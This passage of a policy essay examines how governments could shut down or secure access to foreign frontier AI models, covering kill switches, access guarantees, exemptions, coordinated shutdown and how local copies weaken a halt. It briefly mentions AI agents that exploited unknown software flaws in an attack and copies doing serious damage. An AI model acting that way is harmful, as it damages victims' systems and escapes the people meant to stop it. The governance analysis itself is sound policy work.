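But Miotti was talking about attacks launched from British data centres and dangerous systems being developed in Britain, which the government's reply does not address. A power to shut down systems in Britain would be useful even if it couldn't reach systems in other countries.

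Even within Britain, a minister might have only crude control over AI systems. Amro Awad, a researcher quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, says that Britain has substantial computing infrastructure, but that foreign cloud companies own most of it and operate it through their own control planes. A minister could cut the power to a data centre, but stopping one model while leaving the rest running would probably require the foreign company's help. If the company refused, Britain could stop the dangerous system only by shutting down every other service in the building.

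The government can also rely on the AI Security Institute only if the institute has access to foreign models. LBC cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute and made it available only to vetted American organisations. If so, the government was relying on an institute that could not test one of the most important models.

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* proposes that Britain accept credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. This is more sensible than either extreme because Britain could avoid repeating every foreign safety test and still have a domestic kill switch if the assurances turned out to be wrong.

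### What each remedy protects

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey examine how countries other than the United States and China could protect their access. They consider competing directly with those two countries all but impossible. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) lists their five recommendations:

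- Run frontier AI locally instead of trying to build a British frontier model.
- Record loss of access on national risk registers and in procurement terms.
- Negotiate access guarantees between governments, not through commercial contracts.
- Invest in the AI capability that a mid-sized country can afford, especially in training people.
- Keep spending on basic cyber security.

Basic security is useful whether or not a foreign state cuts off access. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the AI-assisted attacks documented so far relied on unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They argue that a pound spent fixing such weaknesses currently buys more protection than a pound spent training an advanced model. But in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws, which patching alone would not have fixed.

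Recording a risk makes officials plan for it but does not restore a service. The table compares measures that could do more.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local deployment | Service during a foreign cut-off | Updates and replacement chips; shutdown becomes harder |
| Guarantee between governments | Access if the other state changes its policy | A supplier's bankruptcy; a state that breaks its promise |
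| Advance notice | Time to switch to a fallback | Services with no fallback |
| Exemption for essential services | Organisations on the list | Everyone else; misuse through an exempt account |
| Second supplier | Service if one company fails | An order that covers both companies |
| Incident channel | Time to trace and contain an attack | States that ignore a warning |
| Coordinated shutdown | People at risk from copies in several countries | Copies in states that do not take part |

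A guarantee between governments would have to include terms for national-security emergencies, when a state is most likely to cut others off. The United States could promise allied users the same treatment as domestic ones, so that a safety order would apply to both and a partial restoration of access would include both. On 26 June, that would have let allied hospitals and cyber agencies apply for the list on the same terms as American ones. An absolute promise of access would be unwise, because it could oblige the United States to keep a dangerous model running. A guarantee would not help if the developer ran out of money, a risk that Woodward and Rogoyski also raise.

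Even a few hours' notice can help. On 12 June, about nine hours passed between the call that Anthropic's source described and the loss of access. A service that needed six hours to switch models would have avoided any interruption if warned at 13:00. If warned only when the letter arrived, it would have been down for about an hour and 20 minutes. Notice may also alert an attacker, so a government could warn essential services that the model might stop, without saying why. If an agent is already doing serious damage, the shutdown should not wait for notice.

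The June episode also suggests that exemptions are easier to apply by organisation than by nationality. Anthropic could not sort millions of users by nationality in an evening, but two weeks later Commerce exempted named organisations together with their foreign employees. A developer usually knows which organisation holds a business account. Governments could agree in advance on a list of exempt hospitals, utilities and cyber agencies, and update it as accounts change. Exempt accounts would need restricted permissions, as in any staged shutdown.

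The Korea Times (2026) argues that countries able to switch easily between several frontier models are harder to coerce. This works only if no single government can restrict all the models. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited its new models to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

Suppose an American supplier has a 1% chance a year of failing independently and a 3% chance of losing its licence under an order that covers every American supplier. Adding a second American supplier with the same risks cuts the annual chance of losing all supply from about 4% to about 3%. Adding a supplier in another country instead, with an unrelated 4% risk, cuts it to 0.16%. The non-American supplier may offer a weaker model, and it may be less independent than it looks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States has reportedly considered restricting American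 use of Chinese open-weight models. If allies had to do the same, one government would control both their main supply and their fallback.

An incident channel would let governments exchange warnings and evidence quickly. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations only when they discussed some stolen credentials. Two organisations in rival states might never have that conversation. Chatham House lists emergency backchannels, shared monitoring and kill switches among the basic tools of global governance, but considers them unworkable without the United States and its AI companies.

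Coordinated shutdown goes further, because several governments would stop the same system together. Barnett and colleagues propose that governments develop the technical means for a joint halt before they need it. This would partly answer the British objection that a model stopped at home keeps running abroad. However, a false alarm in one country could interrupt services in every participating country. Each government should therefore be able to examine the evidence before it joins a shutdown, unless an attack is already under way on its own territory.

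### How local copies weaken a shutdown

Local deployment protects access best when the host country has the weights, the machines and the right to run both without anyone else's permission. These conditions also make the model harder to stop. Suppose a developer supplies copies to ten allied governments and then discovers a dangerous fault. If each government independently has a 95% chance of stopping its copy within a day, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If the developer instead hosted one model for all ten governments, it could stop the model without relying on them.

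A permission that expires could limit this problem, but someone has to renew it. The table shows who can stop a local copy under different rules, assuming the host does not cut the power or bypass the control.

| Who must renew the permission | Only the developer's state wants a stop | Only the host state wants a stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's state | Stops | Keeps running |
| The host state | Keeps running | Stops |
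| Both states | Stops | Stops |
| Either state | Keeps running | Keeps running |

No rule can fully protect the host from a foreign cut-off and also let the developer's state stop a dangerous copy. Requiring renewal from both the host and the developer's state is best for safety, but it gives the developer's state a kill switch. If only the host's renewal is required, its access is protected, but stopping a dangerous copy depends on the host.

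A delay could reduce the conflict. The host could stop its copy at once, while a refusal by the developer's state would take effect only after 14 days. Hospitals would have those two weeks to move to another model, and the two governments could compare evidence. The delay works reasonably well if the danger threatens the host, which then has a strong reason to stop the copy itself, but it works badly if the copy is attacking other countries and the host benefits from keeping it on. The agreement could allow a faster stop in that case if a third government has seen the evidence and approves.

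Export controls could also prevent a host from getting a local copy. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest target for such controls, so the United States has a stronger legal basis for refusing to export a copy than for blocking remote access. After delivery, the United States could still withhold updates, and a host that kept running an old version to avoid a foreign cut-off might have to do without fixes to the model's safeguards.

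### Checks between states

Domestic checks on a shutdown order give little protection to people in other countries. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The June letter did not go through any review between departments either, so the State Department, which handles relations with allies, had no formal say in an order that cut them off. Requiring officials to consult the State Department would add little time if someone there was on call.

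The state issuing an order could also notify affected governments when it notifies the company, and share the evidence with them in confidence. Britain's AI Security Institute had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards, so it could have offered a second opinion on Amazon's report within days. Chatham House criticises the June restrictions partly because they excluded foreign safety institutes, which weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. It also argues that Washington's repeated policy changes confuse markets and make international cooperation harder.

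If the order lasts longer than a few days, a court deciding whether to extend it could hear from foreign governments and customers as well as the company. Some of them can already sue in American courts, but a lawsuit over export law is a slow and uncertain way to restore a hospital's service. An agreement between states could give affected governments a right to written reasons and a reply within a week.

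The state that controls the supply has its own reasons not to cut others off. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where the possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS helped persuade Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. Unexplained restrictions on AI could likewise push allies to build expensive duplicates, and American companies could lose customers. This pressure works over years, so it may discourage a government from cutting off access repeatedly, but it will not help a service that has just lost its model.

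Affected governments should have a right to notice, reasons and a hearing, but not a veto over the initial shutdown order. If every country that used a model had to agree before anyone could stop it, a single government that profited from the model could keep it running during an attack.
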